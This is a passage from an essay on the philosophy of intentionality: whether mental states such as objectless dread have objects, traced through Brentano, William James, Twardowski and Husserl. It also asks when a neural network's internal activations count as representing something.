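# Mental states without objects, and when an AI system's internal states represent something

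## What it means for a state to have an object

Most mental states are about something. A belief that the train is late concerns the train, and a wish for coffee concerns coffee. Philosophers call this property intentionality, though it has no special connection to intending to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds and mental states "to represent, or to stand for" something else, whether an object, a property or a situation. Philosophers have disagreed since the late nineteenth century over whether every mental state has this power. Artificial neural networks have raised the further question of whether the numbers inside a computer program can have it too.

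Suppose a woman is afraid of a dog that is running at her. Her nephew is afraid of a ghost in the attic. Her brother wakes up feeling dread, but when he asks himself what he dreads, he can't find anything.

The dog exists and the ghost does not, so in one sense the boy's fear has no object. But his fear is still directed at a ghost, which he can describe as living behind the water tank and coming out at night, even though there is no such thing in the attic. The brother's dread seems different. He has no dog, ghost or imagined calamity in mind, and his dread does not seem to be *of* anything. So "no object" can mean that a state is directed at something that does not exist or that it is directed at nothing, and an argument for one of these claims does not establish the other.

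It helps to use "object" for whatever a state is about or directed at, whether or not it exists. The boy's fear then has an object, and only the dread might lack one. This usage lets us distinguish a thought about Zeus from a thought about Pegasus, though neither exists. *Talking About Intentional Objects*, a paper on the philosopher Tim Crane's theory, points out that anyone who describes both thoughts as "about nothing" can no longer explain how they differ. Using the word this way does not by itself commit anyone to the view that there are non-existent things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most analytic philosophers reject that view and a minority accept it.

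It is unclear what kind of relation being "about" something is. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, both of them must exist, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed. Franz Brentano, the German philosopher who brought intentionality into modern discussion, noted in 1911 that the person who thinks must exist but the object of the thinking need not. He suggested that mental reference might be better called "quasi-relational", though the term does little to explain how a thought can be about something that doesn't exist.

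### Content and vehicle

Two states can share an object and still differ. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Ava believes that Hesperus is shining but does not believe that Phosphorus is shining, because she does not know that both names refer to the same planet. The two thoughts differ in content, which is the way each presents its object or the world. Content also makes it possible for a state to be mistaken. If the dog in the farmyard only wants to play, the woman's fear wrongly presents it as dangerous.

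Some thoughts don't fit this description well. Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, borrows Victor Caston's example of a person asked to think of a number between one and ten. The person thinks of a number, and a number is neither true nor false. Crane therefore treats content more broadly, as whatever characterises a state's directedness, and reserves truth and falsity for states such as belief. In most disputes about brains and machines, though, the possibility of error is what matters.

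The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries a content, such as the ink on paper of a printed word or, presumably, a pattern of brain activity in the case of a thought. Very different vehicles can stand for the same thing. A picture of a dog, the noun "dog" and the name "Fido" can all stand for a dog, though they have very little in common as marks on a page. A vehicle's properties also don't carry over to what it stands for, so the word "dog" in red ink does not mean a red dog. Someone who finds an interesting pattern inside a brain or a machine has at best found a vehicle, and still has to show that the pattern is about something and what it is about.

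### Brentano's thesis

In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), Brentano sought a feature that would distinguish the subject matter of psychology. An older proposal held that mental phenomena, unlike physical ones, have no extension in space. In the English translation in Rancurello (1966), *Brentano's Empirical Psychology*, Brentano objects that other psychologists disputed this proposal from both sides and that it gave only a negative definition. His own positive definition was that every mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself", and he held that no physical phenomenon does. In judgment a person affirms or denies something, in love they love something, and in desire they desire something. The thesis covers feelings as well as thoughts, so it rules out a dread directed at nothing.

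Brentano called this feature "intentional inexistence", a phrase that has misled people because it seems to refer to things that do not exist. Crane argues that "inexistence" means existence *in* the mental act, as a sound is present in the hearing of it, and has little or nothing to do with nonexistent things. Other readers think Brentano may have meant both. If Crane is right, the thesis of 1874 concerns whether a state can be directed at nothing, and Brentano did not take up nonexistent objects until the appendix of 1911. Tănăsescu reads the 1874 text even more narrowly, arguing that "direction toward an object", one of the phrases in Brentano's definition, does not apply to sensations.

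Brentano knew that feelings were the hard case, because the Scottish philosopher Sir William Hamilton had denied that they have objects. Hamilton granted that nobody thinks without thinking of something or desires without desiring something. But he held that in pleasure and pain consciousness has no object before it, that the feeling and the self are fused, and that everything in the feeling is "subjectively subjective".

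One of Brentano's replies was to point to ordinary speech, in which people are pleased *about* something or grieve *over* something. This shows that many feelings have objects, but Hamilton could have conceded that without giving up the rest of his view. Another reply was that Hamilton's phrase contradicts itself, because where there is no object there is no subject either. Massin (2012), in *The Intentionality of Pleasures and other Feelings, a Brentanian Approach*, thinks that this reply relies too much on Hamilton's unlucky choice of words. Hamilton could have said instead that a feeling's only object is itself.

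Brentano insisted that a state directed at itself is still directed at something. He admitted that he was tempted to say that a person with a cut or a burn has only the pain, with no awareness of anything further. He also allowed that a feeling's object need not lie outside the mind. He suggested that the pleasure of hearing a beautiful sound is really pleasure in the hearing, and that the pleasure may even, in some way, have itself as its object. On his general theory, every mental act has itself as a secondary object, alongside the primary object that it is chiefly about.

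Massin argues the point with a dilemma. If a feeling presents only itself, its content is circular and empty, so nothing distinguishes pleasure from pain. If it presents something more, it is directed at that thing, and Brentano is right. The first half is weak because a philosopher who thinks that feelings can differ simply in how they feel, whatever they present, will deny that a feeling that presents only itself is empty.

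Many philosophers still hold something like Hamilton's view. Searle (1983), in *The nature of Intentional states*, says that a fear must be a fear of something, but that "nervousness, elation, and undirected anxiety" can lack an object. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* replies that a person who is anxious about nothing in particular is at least anxious for himself. As Crane observes, people are not always the best authorities on what their states are about, so the fact that the brother in the farmhouse can't name an object is poor evidence that there is none.

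Brentano's thesis also holds that *only* mental phenomena have objects. By "physical phenomena" Brentano meant appearances such as colours, sounds and warmth, and he was not thinking about machines. Modern writers usually take the thesis to divide mental things from physical things in general. On that reading, if an internal state of a machine is really about something, either the state is mental or Brentano was wrong to make intentionality exclusive to minds. Crane notes that some philosophers already credit plants with a primitive form of intentionality, because plants move towards the light.

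### Two senses of "cognitive"

Suppose the brother's dread really is directed at nothing. Whether it is a cognitive state then depends on which of two senses of "cognitive" we mean.

In the first sense, a state is cognitive if it amounts to knowledge of something. William James had this sense in mind when he asked, in 1885, whether a feeling could be cognitive if there was nothing outside it to know. The woman's fear may qualify, because there is a dog in front of her and she may be right about it. The boy's fear does not, because there is no ghost for him to know. The dread does not qualify either, because it does not even seem to be about anything.

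In the second sense, a state is cognitive if it belongs to the processes that explain intelligent behaviour: attending, remembering, inferring and choosing. The boy's fear clearly qualifies, because it explains why he will not fetch a suitcase from the attic, why he listens for footsteps and why he has worked out which stair creaks. The dread could qualify too. Crane, describing anxiety as an opponent of Brentano might, mentions an inability to concentrate, an obsessive concern with trivial details and jumpy behaviour. A man in that condition may read the same page three times, check the locks twice and turn down an offer he would have accepted the week before, and his dread would be part of the explanation.

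Affecting thought isn't quite enough to make a state cognitive in the second sense. A blow to the head may also explain why a man misreads a page, but nobody counts the blow as part of his thinking. The dread would have to change what he notices and how he weighs his options in a reasonably orderly way, as moods often seem to do. Crane also worries that the behaviour on the list is itself directed at things, since the man fusses over *locks*, and concludes that such a list cannot explain what makes *undirected* anxiety what it is. That is an objection to a definition of anxiety, and it leaves open that a state without an object might have its effects by acting on other states that do have objects.

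The two senses differ in this way because the second, as stated, does not mention an object. Many scientists would add one. In *Intro to the Symposium*, which introduces a collection of papers on the brain and AI, Sprevak and Fallon observe that researchers widely regard representations as essential to explaining cognition. Cognitive psychologists, for example, model decision making as computation over representations. If this is true of every part of cognition, a state with no content could disturb cognition but not be part of it.

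Neither sense matches the old division of the mind into cognition, feeling and volition, which Brentano discusses in connection with Tetens, Mendelssohn and Kant, among others. That division classes dread as a feeling, and so not as cognition, regardless of what the dread is about or what it does.

### The internal states of a neural network

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer contains many simple units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs *x* by a number called a weight, *w*, adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed function *f*:

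*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

For a given input, the outputs of all the units in a layer form a vector, an ordered list of numbers such as (0.2, −1.3, 4.1), with thousands of entries in a large model. This vector is called the layer's activation. It is the nearest thing a network has to a passing state of mind, because it changes with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

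A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes the usual design, the transformer. It assigns each token a vector, and each layer revises that vector by mixing in information from other tokens, so the vector for "it" can come to reflect which noun "it" refers to. At the end, the model gives a probability for every possible next token, and "be" should get a high probability after "To be or not to".

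Training sets the weights. An algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times, often on trillions of words. Developers then fine-tune the model, or train it further, on examples of good answers and on people's rankings of its replies. This turns a program that continues text into one that holds a conversation.

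Engineers routinely call activations "representations". Millière and Buckner note that engineers use the word loosely, for any activation pattern that correlates with a feature of the input or mediates between one layer and the next. If one entry in a vector tends to rise when a sentence contains a question, the entry represents questions in this loose sense. In the stricter sense that concerns philosophers, a representation is an internal state that has content and affects what the system does because of that content. To represent questions in this sense, the entry would need a content that made a high value on a plain statement a mistake, and the rest of the network would have to use the entry because of that content. Since nearly every activation qualifies in the loose sense, calling an activation a representation does not establish that it qualifies in the strict one.

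That leaves the old question of whether a mental state can lack an object and, if it can, whether such a state is cognitive in either sense of the word. It also leaves the newer question of what would have to be true of a network's activation for it to represent something, in the sense that allows it to be wrong.

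## James on the feeling that has nothing to know, 1884 to 1909

The Aristotelian Society in London heard a paper by William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, in December 1884 on what makes a state of mind a piece of knowledge. The journal *Mind* printed it the next year as "The Function of Cognition". James reprinted it almost unchanged in *The Meaning of Truth* (1909), with new notes and a list of its defects. "Cognitive" in this paper always means amounting to knowledge of something. James assumed that brains or souls produce knowledge, without examining how. He asked what criteria common sense uses to distinguish states of mind that are knowledge of something from those that merely exist.

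James calls any state of consciousness a "feeling", whether it is a toothache or a thought about Newton, when he sets aside whether it is knowledge of anything.

### A universe with one feeling in it

The French philosopher Condillac had imagined a statue that receives one sensation after another, beginning with a smell. James removes the statue and imagines a god creating a single feeling that belongs to no body, has no place in space and is the whole universe. He calls its quality *q*, so that the reader can substitute fragrance, pain or hardness. Some philosophers held that to feel the same thing for ever is to feel nothing. James thought they were wrong, since patients whose neuralgia goes on for days do not stop feeling it, but he lets the feeling last only an instant to avoid the dispute.

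For James, the feeling doesn't know anything. The only thing it could know is *q* itself, which he calls the feeling's quality. He avoids calling *q* its content, which the feeling might then be said to know, because he thinks "content" suggests that the feeling has already split into an act and an object. Nothing in the story so far justifies that assumption. A pain can be sharp without being an awareness of sharpness. James also reserves the word "knowledge" for the cognition of realities, meaning things that exist independently of the feeling said to know them, and this universe has no such things.

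The god now makes a second thing, outside the feeling, that resembles *q*. James says we may then hold that the feeling is cognizant of this new thing, although the feeling itself has not changed. It cannot detect the new thing, because its own *q* is the only one it grasps. James concludes that the function of knowing is "accidental" to a feeling and not part of its being. He compares the feeling to a gun, which merely shoots if nothing is in front of it and hits if something is.

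Some readers will object that a thing in the world can't resemble a feeling. James's letter *q* lets him avoid this objection, because readers who think only feelings resemble feelings can suppose that the god's second creation is another feeling.

### The defence against Green

James argues at length that the lone feeling is a real mental state even though it knows nothing. His opponents are the British followers of Kant and Hegel, above all T. H. Green, who held that relations make things what they are. James quotes Green's claim that a perception detached from all others "is simply nothing", and calls the doctrine egregiously false. The lone feeling is "certainly no psychical zero", he says, but a definite inner fact with a character of its own. It can't date, locate, classify or name anything, and it doesn't know itself as a feeling. James calls it dumb, helpless and useless, but maintains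 that it exists. He doesn't call the bare presence of *q* knowledge himself, but he accepts that others are free to do so.

The defence depends on a distinction that James took from the English philosopher John Grote, between what James calls acquaintance and knowledge-about. Acquaintance is knowing a thing, as one knows a face, and knowledge-about is knowing something about it. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James gives the colour blue and the flavour of a pear as examples of acquaintance. He knows them when he meets them, but he can't describe them or make a blind man guess what blue is like. According to James, Green's school looked for knowledge-about in a bare sensation, found none and concluded that there was nothing there.

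He also thinks that knowledge-about depends on acquaintance, because there has to be something for the further knowledge to be about. If a man passes someone on the stairs without realising that it is his friend's brother, he has still seen the brother. By 1890 James treated the two kinds of knowledge as relative, so the same thought can count as acquaintance compared with a fuller thought and as knowledge-about compared with a simpler one. But even acquaintance requires a reality to be acquainted with, so the feeling doesn't have it until the god has made the second *q*.

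O'Shea (2019), in *William James on Percepts, Concepts, and the Function of Cognition*, thinks James overstated his opponents' case. As O'Shea understands them, they made the weaker claim that an isolated sensation is not enough for knowledge, rather than that it is nothing at all. To know that something is blue, a person needs some grasp of when one can tell colours by looking and when the lighting is deceptive. A newborn may have the sensation without that grasp. The lines James quotes do contain the word "nothing", so he didn't invent the view he attacks. But O'Shea's version is harder to answer. The distinction between acquaintance and knowledge-about does not answer it, because it only names a kind of knowledge that needs no concepts, and the two sides disagree about whether such knowledge exists.

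### Which reality the feeling knows

If the god has made several *q*'s, the feeling resembles all of them equally, so resemblance can't determine which one it knows. James considers this worse than any earlier objection, because it shows that resembling something is not the same as standing for it. Eggs resemble each other without representing each other. The same is true of feelings, since in a world containing only exactly similar toothaches, no toothache would know the others.

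The same doubt remains if we give each *q* its own surroundings and say that the feeling knows the *q* whose surroundings it copies most exactly, because this only adds more resemblance. We can tell which target a gun has hit because the target breaks, and James wants an equally plain sign of which *q* the feeling knows.

He finds one by asking the god for a richer world. Suppose James dreams that a certain man dies, and the man does die at that moment. If this is his only such dream, its details differ from those of the real death and he does nothing about it, everyone will call it a coincidence. But if he has such dreams constantly, they match the real events point for point, and on waking he acts on them at once and gets ahead of neighbours who have not yet heard the news, people would probably have to admit that he was clairvoyant and that his dreams meant those real events. If he could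 also change the course of events from inside the dream, no doubt would remain. The practical consequences of the dreams therefore matter as well as their match with events.

James applies the same test to ordinary people. If you have a toothache just like mine but never sympathize, offer a remedy, or otherwise act as if I had one, he denies that your toothache is knowledge of mine. If you poke the fire in my room and warm yourself at it, he says that is the fire you have in mind. In practice, he adds, people first learn which thing someone means from what he does, and only then suppose that his feeling resembles it.

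In James's formula for perception, a feeling knows a reality if it resembles that reality and operates on it, directly or indirectly. It operates indirectly by changing something else that is continuous with that reality. This gives four cases, since a feeling can resemble a reality and operate on it, only resemble it, only operate on it, or do neither.

| Does the feeling resemble a reality? | Does it operate on that reality? | James's verdict | Example |
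|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Knowledge | A man sees the fire in the room and pokes it |
| Yes | No | Dream | A single dream of a death happens to match the event and leads to no action |
| No, or only in part | Yes | Error | James picks up another man's umbrella, meaning to take his own |
| No | No | A merely subjective state | The feeling of *q* is alone in its universe |

In the 1885 paper, James names only the first three. He addresses the fourth in the *Principles*, where he says that a state which neither resembles nor operates on any known reality has "no cognitive worth". Early in the paper he applies the word "dream" to the lone feeling, which has nothing outside it to resemble, but he later restricts it to states that resemble a reality without acting on it.

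Of the two conditions, what a feeling leads a person to act on determines which thing it is about, and resemblance determines whether it is right about that thing. James comes close to saying this when he imagines two people who perceive one object differently. Each may accept that the other's percept is about the object, because it leads to changes in the object, and still call the percept "all false and wrong" because it doesn't resemble the object. If resemblance were the only condition, a feeling that resembled nothing would be about nothing, so it could never be mistaken. Modern theories based on what information a state carries and how a system uses it must also allow a state to be wrong about what it represents.

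But the final formula conflicts with the first thing James said in favour of the lone feeling. When the god made a second *q*, James counted the feeling as cognizant of it because of resemblance alone. By the final formula that feeling is only dreaming, because it doesn't operate on anything. James partly concedes this when he says there is practically no test of whether the feeling of a bare quality means to represent it, since nobody can do anything to an abstract quality. O'Shea points out that the comparison with the gun also conflicts with the rest of the paper. It suggests that a feeling has a direction of its own before there is anything for it to hit, but elsewhere James makes direction depend on practical consequences.

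The umbrella example is also a problem. If action settles which reality a feeling intends, James intends the umbrella he picks up. Yet he says he meant his own and can't be said to know either umbrella. So he is relying on an intention that his action at that moment does not reveal.

There are also things nobody can operate on. In the *Principles* James observes that whenever he perceives Orion he is "cognitively present" to it, though he has no effect on it. The 1885 formula would make the sight of a constellation a dream, unless pointing it out to a friend or turning a telescope towards it counts as operating on something continuous with it. The tests in the *Principles* are looser. A state of mind there takes cognizance of a reality, "truly or falsely", if it either resembles the psychologist's idea of that reality or operates on the reality itself. But a few lines later James says the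 psychologist may be in doubt when a state resembles a reality without operating on it, and he brings in the dream of the death again. He seems not to have decided whether resemblance without action is enough.

James's Harvard colleague Josiah Royce raised a more radical worry. Even if a dream mirrored the whole universe, and every act in the dream had a matching act in the world, someone could still say that this was only harmony and that nothing made the dream refer to the world. Royce thought that reference requires an all-inclusive mind, which contains both the thing and the idea and uses the idea as a symbol for the thing. In 1885 James set the worry aside as metaphysics. In 1909 he admitted that he had been unable to refute Royce at the time, and said that the philosopher D. S. Miller had since helped him see that workings people can experience would connect idea and thing just as well.

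### Thoughts that resemble nothing

People know many things that they neither picture nor touch. To see what such knowledge consists of, James opened a book at random and read that Newton saw God's handiwork in the heavens as plainly as Paley saw it in the animal kingdom. He then tried to recall what had passed through his mind as he read. For "heavens", "handiwork" and "God" he found only the words. "Animal kingdom" had brought a faint impression of the zoology museum in Cambridge, Massachusetts, possibly of its steps. "Paley" had brought a small dark leather book, and "Newton" the lower right-hand corner of a curling wig. He had understood the sentence, though none of this resembles what it is about.

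So James extended the formula. According to *The Meaning of Truth*, a thought knows a reality when it "actually or potentially terminates in a percept" that operates on that reality, resembles it or is otherwise connected with it or its context. If a critic doubts that James means the real Paley, James can fetch the leather volume, find the passages and show him the animals they describe. If the doubt is about Newton, he can get Newton's works and portraits. Either demonstration would end with something the critic can perceive, and James doesn't have to carry it out as long as he could.

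The extended formula is much more permissive than the one for perception. A percept has to resemble its reality and operate on it, but the percept at the end of a train of thought need only do one of these or be "otherwise connected". Almost any two things are connected by some route. A thought of Newton could lead through his wig to a wigmaker's shop without being a thought about wigmakers. James's main safeguard is that a thought has to develop along lines already suggested in it, which the thinker feels as a direction or "fringe". O'Shea notes that James moves between this felt direction and the actual steps that lead to the object without distinguishing them sharply. The difference matters because a person could strongly feel that a thought was heading toward an object without being able to reach it.

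Ten years later James relied mainly on the steps that lead from a thought to its object. In "The Tigers in India", part of his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, he asked how people sitting in a lecture hall can know tigers on another continent. Scholastic philosophers gave the tigers a special "intentional existence" in the mind, an idea Brentano had revived in 1874. James thought this mystery unnecessary. He held that a thought points to tigers by having associations and consequences in action that would lead to the tigers or their surroundings if someone followed them. The thinker would reject a jaguar presented as a tiger, for example, and would accept a real tiger. James compared this pointing to the way a stone in one field can fit a hole in another, even though nobody has carried it across.

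This helps explain the case of the man who walks off with the wrong umbrella. He would put it back when he noticed the unfamiliar handle, and that shows which umbrella he meant.

### What the argument rests on

James's denial that the lone feeling knows anything is partly a choice about how to use the word "know". He says he is following common usage, and he allows others to depart from it. Someone who calls the bare presence of *q* knowledge is not mistaken about the feeling. But his claim that a matching reality leaves the feeling unchanged does not depend on usage. If that claim is right, nobody could tell whether a feeling is knowledge by examining the feeling alone.

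The distinction between quality and content is less secure. James introduces it in a series of questions about whether it would be "quite safe" to equate the quality of a feeling with a feeling of that quality. Brentano thought that every mental act has itself as a secondary object, so he would reply that even the lone feeling is aware of itself. James does reject a related principle from the Scottish philosopher J. F. Ferrier, that whoever knows anything must also know himself. His reason, again an appeal to usage, is that common sense never uses this principle to tell knowledge from other states.

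Even if James is right that the feeling has no reality to know, it could still have an object in the wider sense, as the boy's fear of the ghost in the attic does. Only the remark about quality and content bears on whether *q* is directed at anything. James was skeptical of shared objects that don't exist. He says there are as many Ivanhoes as there are minds acquainted with Scott's story, however alike those Ivanhoes are. In his view, readers would be thinking of the same Ivanhoe only if a change invented by one reader immediately changed every other reader's version.

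James's account also depends on a critic who decides what is real. James admits that the only warrant for calling something a reality is the faith of the inquirer, who may decide next year that it was an illusion. A critic who believed in ghosts would therefore have to credit the boy with being right about something. James accepts this, and claims only that what we say about knowledge is as well founded as what we say about anything else. That seems fair for ordinary cases. The judgment that the lone feeling knows nothing is safer still, because James has stipulated that nothing else exists, and no critic's belief can change that. In the *Principles* he applies the same reasoning to an Absolute Mind that included everything. It would have no realities outside it, so a psychologist could describe its thoughts but could not call them knowledge.

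James assumes without argument that cognition is a function of consciousness, which rules out knowledge in anything unconscious. But his own examples suggest that the premise adds nothing to his account. The toothaches are conscious and know each other no better than the eggs do, so consciousness does nothing to determine what a state is about. Resemblance and action determine that, and unconscious things can resemble other things and affect them, so one can try the same four cases on the activations of a neural network. A reader who keeps the premise can still say that a machine state which met both conditions would not be knowledge in James's sense, but would need a reason that isn't in James's paper.

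### What James changed in 1909

When James reprinted the paper he listed four defects in it:

1. He had perhaps given too much prominence to resemblance, which is fundamental to knowing truly but which people often do without.
2. He had put too much emphasis on operating on the object itself. Such action is often missing, or people act instead on other things related to the object.
3. He had not properly developed the general idea of workability, by which he now meant an idea's satisfactory adaptation to a particular reality. Pointing, fitting, operating and resembling were all special cases of it, and it was this adaptation that made an idea true.
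4. He had treated percepts as the only realm of reality, and he now gave concepts an equal place.

The second admission resolves the case of Orion, and the first changes the table. If a state can know a reality without resembling it, then acting on something that one's idea doesn't resemble is no longer always an error. A sailor can steer correctly by a chart symbol that looks nothing like a lighthouse. On the later view, his idea is false when it fails to work, as when following it puts the ship on the rocks. James denied that this made truth a matter of convenience, independent of any object. In the 1909 preface he says that in countless cases an idea works only because its object exists.

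After all four changes, James still required a reality outside the idea, a critic who vouches for it, and a world of experience that connects the idea to that reality. The universe of *q* has none of these, so the lone feeling still knows nothing.

### Fear without an object

James also wrote about emotions that have no object, but as part of a separate theory, that an emotion is the feeling of changes in one's own body. In *What is an Emotion?* (1884), he argued that when a man sees a bear, his body reacts first and his feeling of those reactions is the fear. This reversed the ordinary view that the man feels afraid and then trembles. In support, James pointed to asylum patients with "unmotived" fear, anger or melancholy. In chapter 25 of the *Principles* he called such emotion "objectless", and thought it the clearest evidence that emotions arise directly from a physical process in the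 nerves.

One of James's cases comes from the physician R. M. Bucke, who described attacks of terror in people with nervous dyspepsia. In the middle of an afternoon the patient's heart begins to pound, shocks run through his body, and within minutes he is intensely afraid. "He is not afraid of anything; he is simply afraid," Bucke writes. The patient's mind is clear, but when he looks for a cause he sees none. A friend of James's who had similar attacks found that the dread left him as soon as he managed to breathe deeply and hold himself upright.

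The friend's report is the better evidence, because the fear ended immediately after a change in the body. Bucke's patient shows that fear can come without anything to be afraid of, but some disorder of the brain might have caused both the pounding heart and the terror. James also knew of cases in which morbid fear occurs with a fairly calm heart. He suggested that the brain might then be hallucinating the bodily changes, but said he knew of no observations that would test this. Such cases prove less than he claimed, because he counts a pounding heart as support for his theory without letting a calm one count against it.

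James said that a person who had no sensation from his body but reported the same emotions as before would refute his theory. The nearest case he could find was a fifteen-year-old shoemaker's apprentice who had no sensation except through one eye and one ear. The boy showed shame, grief and fear of punishment, and quarrelled with the hospital attendants. James wrote to the boy's doctor, Strümpell, who replied that the case did not exactly favour the theory but did not positively refute it either. James answered that nobody had asked the boy whether he felt these emotions, and that he might have shown only their outward signs.

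James's emotion chapter and "The Function of Cognition" use "object" in different senses. In the chapter, an object is whatever excites the emotion, whether it is physically present or only thought of. An objectless fear is one that no fitting object has set off, though almost any stimulus may set off fear in a patient disposed to terror. In the paper, the lone feeling of *q* has no body or surroundings, and it lacks a reality that it could know. Bucke's patient has a heart that really is pounding, and if his terror is the feeling of that pounding, it has a reality to know. James's friend even acted on his heart, trying to slow it during his attacks. By the formula of 1885, his dread would be knowledge if it also resembled what his heart was doing. So James's best example of an objectless emotion may have an object, the pounding of the patient's heart. Later writers on moods have disagreed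 about whether the terror is about the pounding or merely made up of how the pounding feels, which is again the question of content and quality.

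## Ideas and feelings said to lack objects, from Twardowski to the dispute over moods

In his *Theory of Science* (1837), the Bohemian philosopher Bernard Bolzano claimed that some ideas have no object. His examples include the ideas *nothing*, *a round square* and *a golden mountain*. People understand these expressions and can use them to say true things, such as that there is no golden mountain, but nothing corresponds to them.

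This was awkward for the pupils of Franz Brentano, who taught that every mental phenomenon has an object. One pupil, the Polish philosopher Kazimierz Twardowski, replied in a short book in 1894, translated into English as *On the Content and Object of Presentations* (1977). One chapter deals with "so-called 'objectless' presentations". The Brentano school used "presentation" to mean having anything before the mind, whether by seeing, remembering or merely thinking of it.

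### Twardowski on the golden mountain

Twardowski held that every presentation has both a content, which belongs to the thinker's mind, and an object, which is what the thinker is thinking of. Tienson, in *Kasimir Twardowski on the content of presentations*, describes the content as whatever makes a presentation present one particular object and no other. A golden mountain would be made of gold, but the content of a thought about it is not. That content exists whenever someone thinks of the mountain, even though the mountain does not exist. Two contents can also share an object. Twardowski's example was Salzburg, which a person can think of as Mozart's birthplace or as the city on the site of Roman Juvavum.

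Twardowski held that Bolzano had mistaken presentations whose objects do not exist for presentations without objects. Whether the object exists is a separate question, which a person answers by making a judgment. *Act, Object, Content* treats judgment as central to Twardowski's solution. Someone who denies that there is a golden mountain must already be thinking of one, or they would have nothing in particular to deny.

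Twardowski treated the round square in the same way. The roundness and the squareness belong to the object, which is why it can't exist. If the content were round and square, it couldn't exist either, and nobody could understand the phrase well enough to see that there are no such things. He treated *nothing* differently, arguing that the word doesn't name anything and has a use only in combination with other words, as "and" and "if" do. Someone who says that nothing is in the cupboard is denying that anything is there, not thinking of an object called nothing, so Bolzano's example doesn't involve a presentation at all.

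According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kazimierz Twardowski*, Twardowski's distinction between content and object is a psychological counterpart of Gottlob Frege's distinction between sense and reference, and Brentano's pupils Edmund Husserl and Alexius Meinong adopted it. Michon, in *Twardowski on Content and Meaning*, also credits the notion of content with solving the problem of objectless presentations. This solution requires a theory that speaks of objects with contradictory properties, which many philosophers would rather avoid. Husserl also thought the distinction too crude. In a passage reprinted in a modern anthology as *Presentational content*, he complains that it "will not remotely suffice", because the word "content" covers several different things.

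It is also doubtful that Twardowski refuted Bolzano. Nowara, in *The Bolzanian conception of objectless representations and its interpratation by K. Twardowski*, argues that Twardowski misread Bolzano's basic concepts. Bolzano's ideas were primarily parts of propositions, which are true or false whether or not anyone thinks them, while Twardowski was describing events in people's minds. If Bolzano meant only that no thing falls under the idea of a golden mountain, Twardowski could have agreed with him.

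Twardowski's distinction between content and object explains a boy's fear of a ghost in the attic, which has a content and an object that doesn't exist. It doesn't explain the dread of his uncle, who wakes up with the feeling and can't find anything that he dreads. We can say that a thought has a non-existent object only because we can say what would have to exist for that object to exist. For a thought about the golden mountain, that is a mountain made of gold. The uncle can't say what would have to exist for his dread to have an existing object.

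Twardowski opens *On the Content and Object of Presentations* with Brentano's doctrine that every mental state has an object. He doesn't argue for it, and describes it as "hardly contested by anyone". But Sir William Hamilton had denied that pleasure and pain have objects, as Brentano had pointed out twenty years earlier.

### Husserl on burns and obscure wishes

In section 15 of the fifth of his *Logical Investigations* (1900–1901), Husserl concluded that the word "feeling" covers two kinds of experience, which Drummond calls intentional feelings and feeling-sensations. Joy at good news is an intentional feeling, since a person can't have it without having the news in mind. The pain of a burnt finger is a feeling-sensation, which Husserl classed with the felt roughness of a surface. The person may then perceive the finger by means of the pain, but the pain alone isn't directed at the finger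 or at anything else.

On Husserl's account, a sensation of pleasure and a joy directed at an object usually occur together. A man who hears good news feels a glow of pleasure and also rejoices over the news. The glow may continue after he has stopped thinking about the news, and then the sensation remains without the directed joy.

On this view, the uncle's dread might be a sensation like the pain of a burn, but without a place in the body. Husserl also considered the restlessness people sometimes feel when they wish for something without knowing what. He allowed that this state might be a mere sensation, but it might also be directed at something indeterminate. For example, a man who hears a rustle in the dark thinks that *something* is there before he has any idea what it is. His thought has an object, although it leaves almost everything about that object open.

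The philosopher Mauro Rossi made a similar proposal about moods in 2019, which Cassaghi (2024), in *I Don't Feel like That*, reports as the view that moods are directed at undetermined objects. The uncle would then dread something without knowing what it was. The man who hears the rustle can turn on a light and find a mouse, but it is much less clear what would count as the uncle finding out what he had been dreading. Suppose that at noon he remembers an unpaid tax bill, and his dread at once becomes dread of the bill. He may have dreaded the bill all along, or he may have been in a state that would have attached to whatever bad thing he remembered first.

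### Causes and objects

When the uncle says he is anxious about nothing, he may mean that he doesn't know why he is anxious, or that there is nothing he is anxious about. People confuse the two because they use "about" for both. Kind (2013), in *The Case Against Representationalism About Moods*, gives the example of someone who is grumpy about losing a close soccer match. This may mean only that the loss caused her mood, which may be no more directed at the match than at anything else.

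A state can have a known cause but no object. If the uncle drank four cups of coffee at midnight, he may know why he feels dread at five in the morning, but he doesn't dread coffee. A woman who has driven over the same bridge for years may suddenly be terrified of it without knowing why, so a state can also have an object but no known cause. According to Grzankowski and Textor, part of our ordinary idea of a mood is that particular things can cause it without it being about them.

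Anthony Kenny, in *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963), thought that people who call their moods objectless are often mistaken. He held that each emotion has what the scholastics called a formal object, a description that a thing must seem to fit for someone to feel that emotion towards it. A person can fear a dog, an exam or a lump in the neck, but only if it seems dangerous or bad in some way. Kenny says that on some days everything seems black to a depressed person for no reason, but that "pointless depression is not objectless depression", because the things that seem black are its objects.

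John Searle disagreed in 1983 and offered a test. If someone reports a belief, it always makes sense to ask what they believe, and they can't reply that they just have a belief without believing anything. But someone who is asked what they are nervous about can properly reply that they are just nervous. This shows something about how we report nervousness, but Kind cites Craig DeLancey's argument that a mood might have an object, or a series of unrelated objects, that the person isn't aware of.

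How the mood ends doesn't show whether it had an object either. If paying the tax bill ends the uncle's dread, the bill may have been its object or only its cause. James's friend ended his attacks of dread by breathing deeply, but that doesn't mean he had been dreading shallow breath. It would be better evidence if the dread had made the uncle act in ways related to the bill in particular before he remembered it, such as avoiding the drawer where he keeps his letters or starting to count his savings. But we can suppose that it had no such effect in the case to be explained.

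### Dread of everything

Many philosophers reply that moods do have an object. According to Cassaghi's survey of the literature, Tim Crane, Robert Solomon and Peter Goldie hold that a mood is directed at the whole world. In Solomon's words, moods cast "happy glows or somber shadows on every object and incident".

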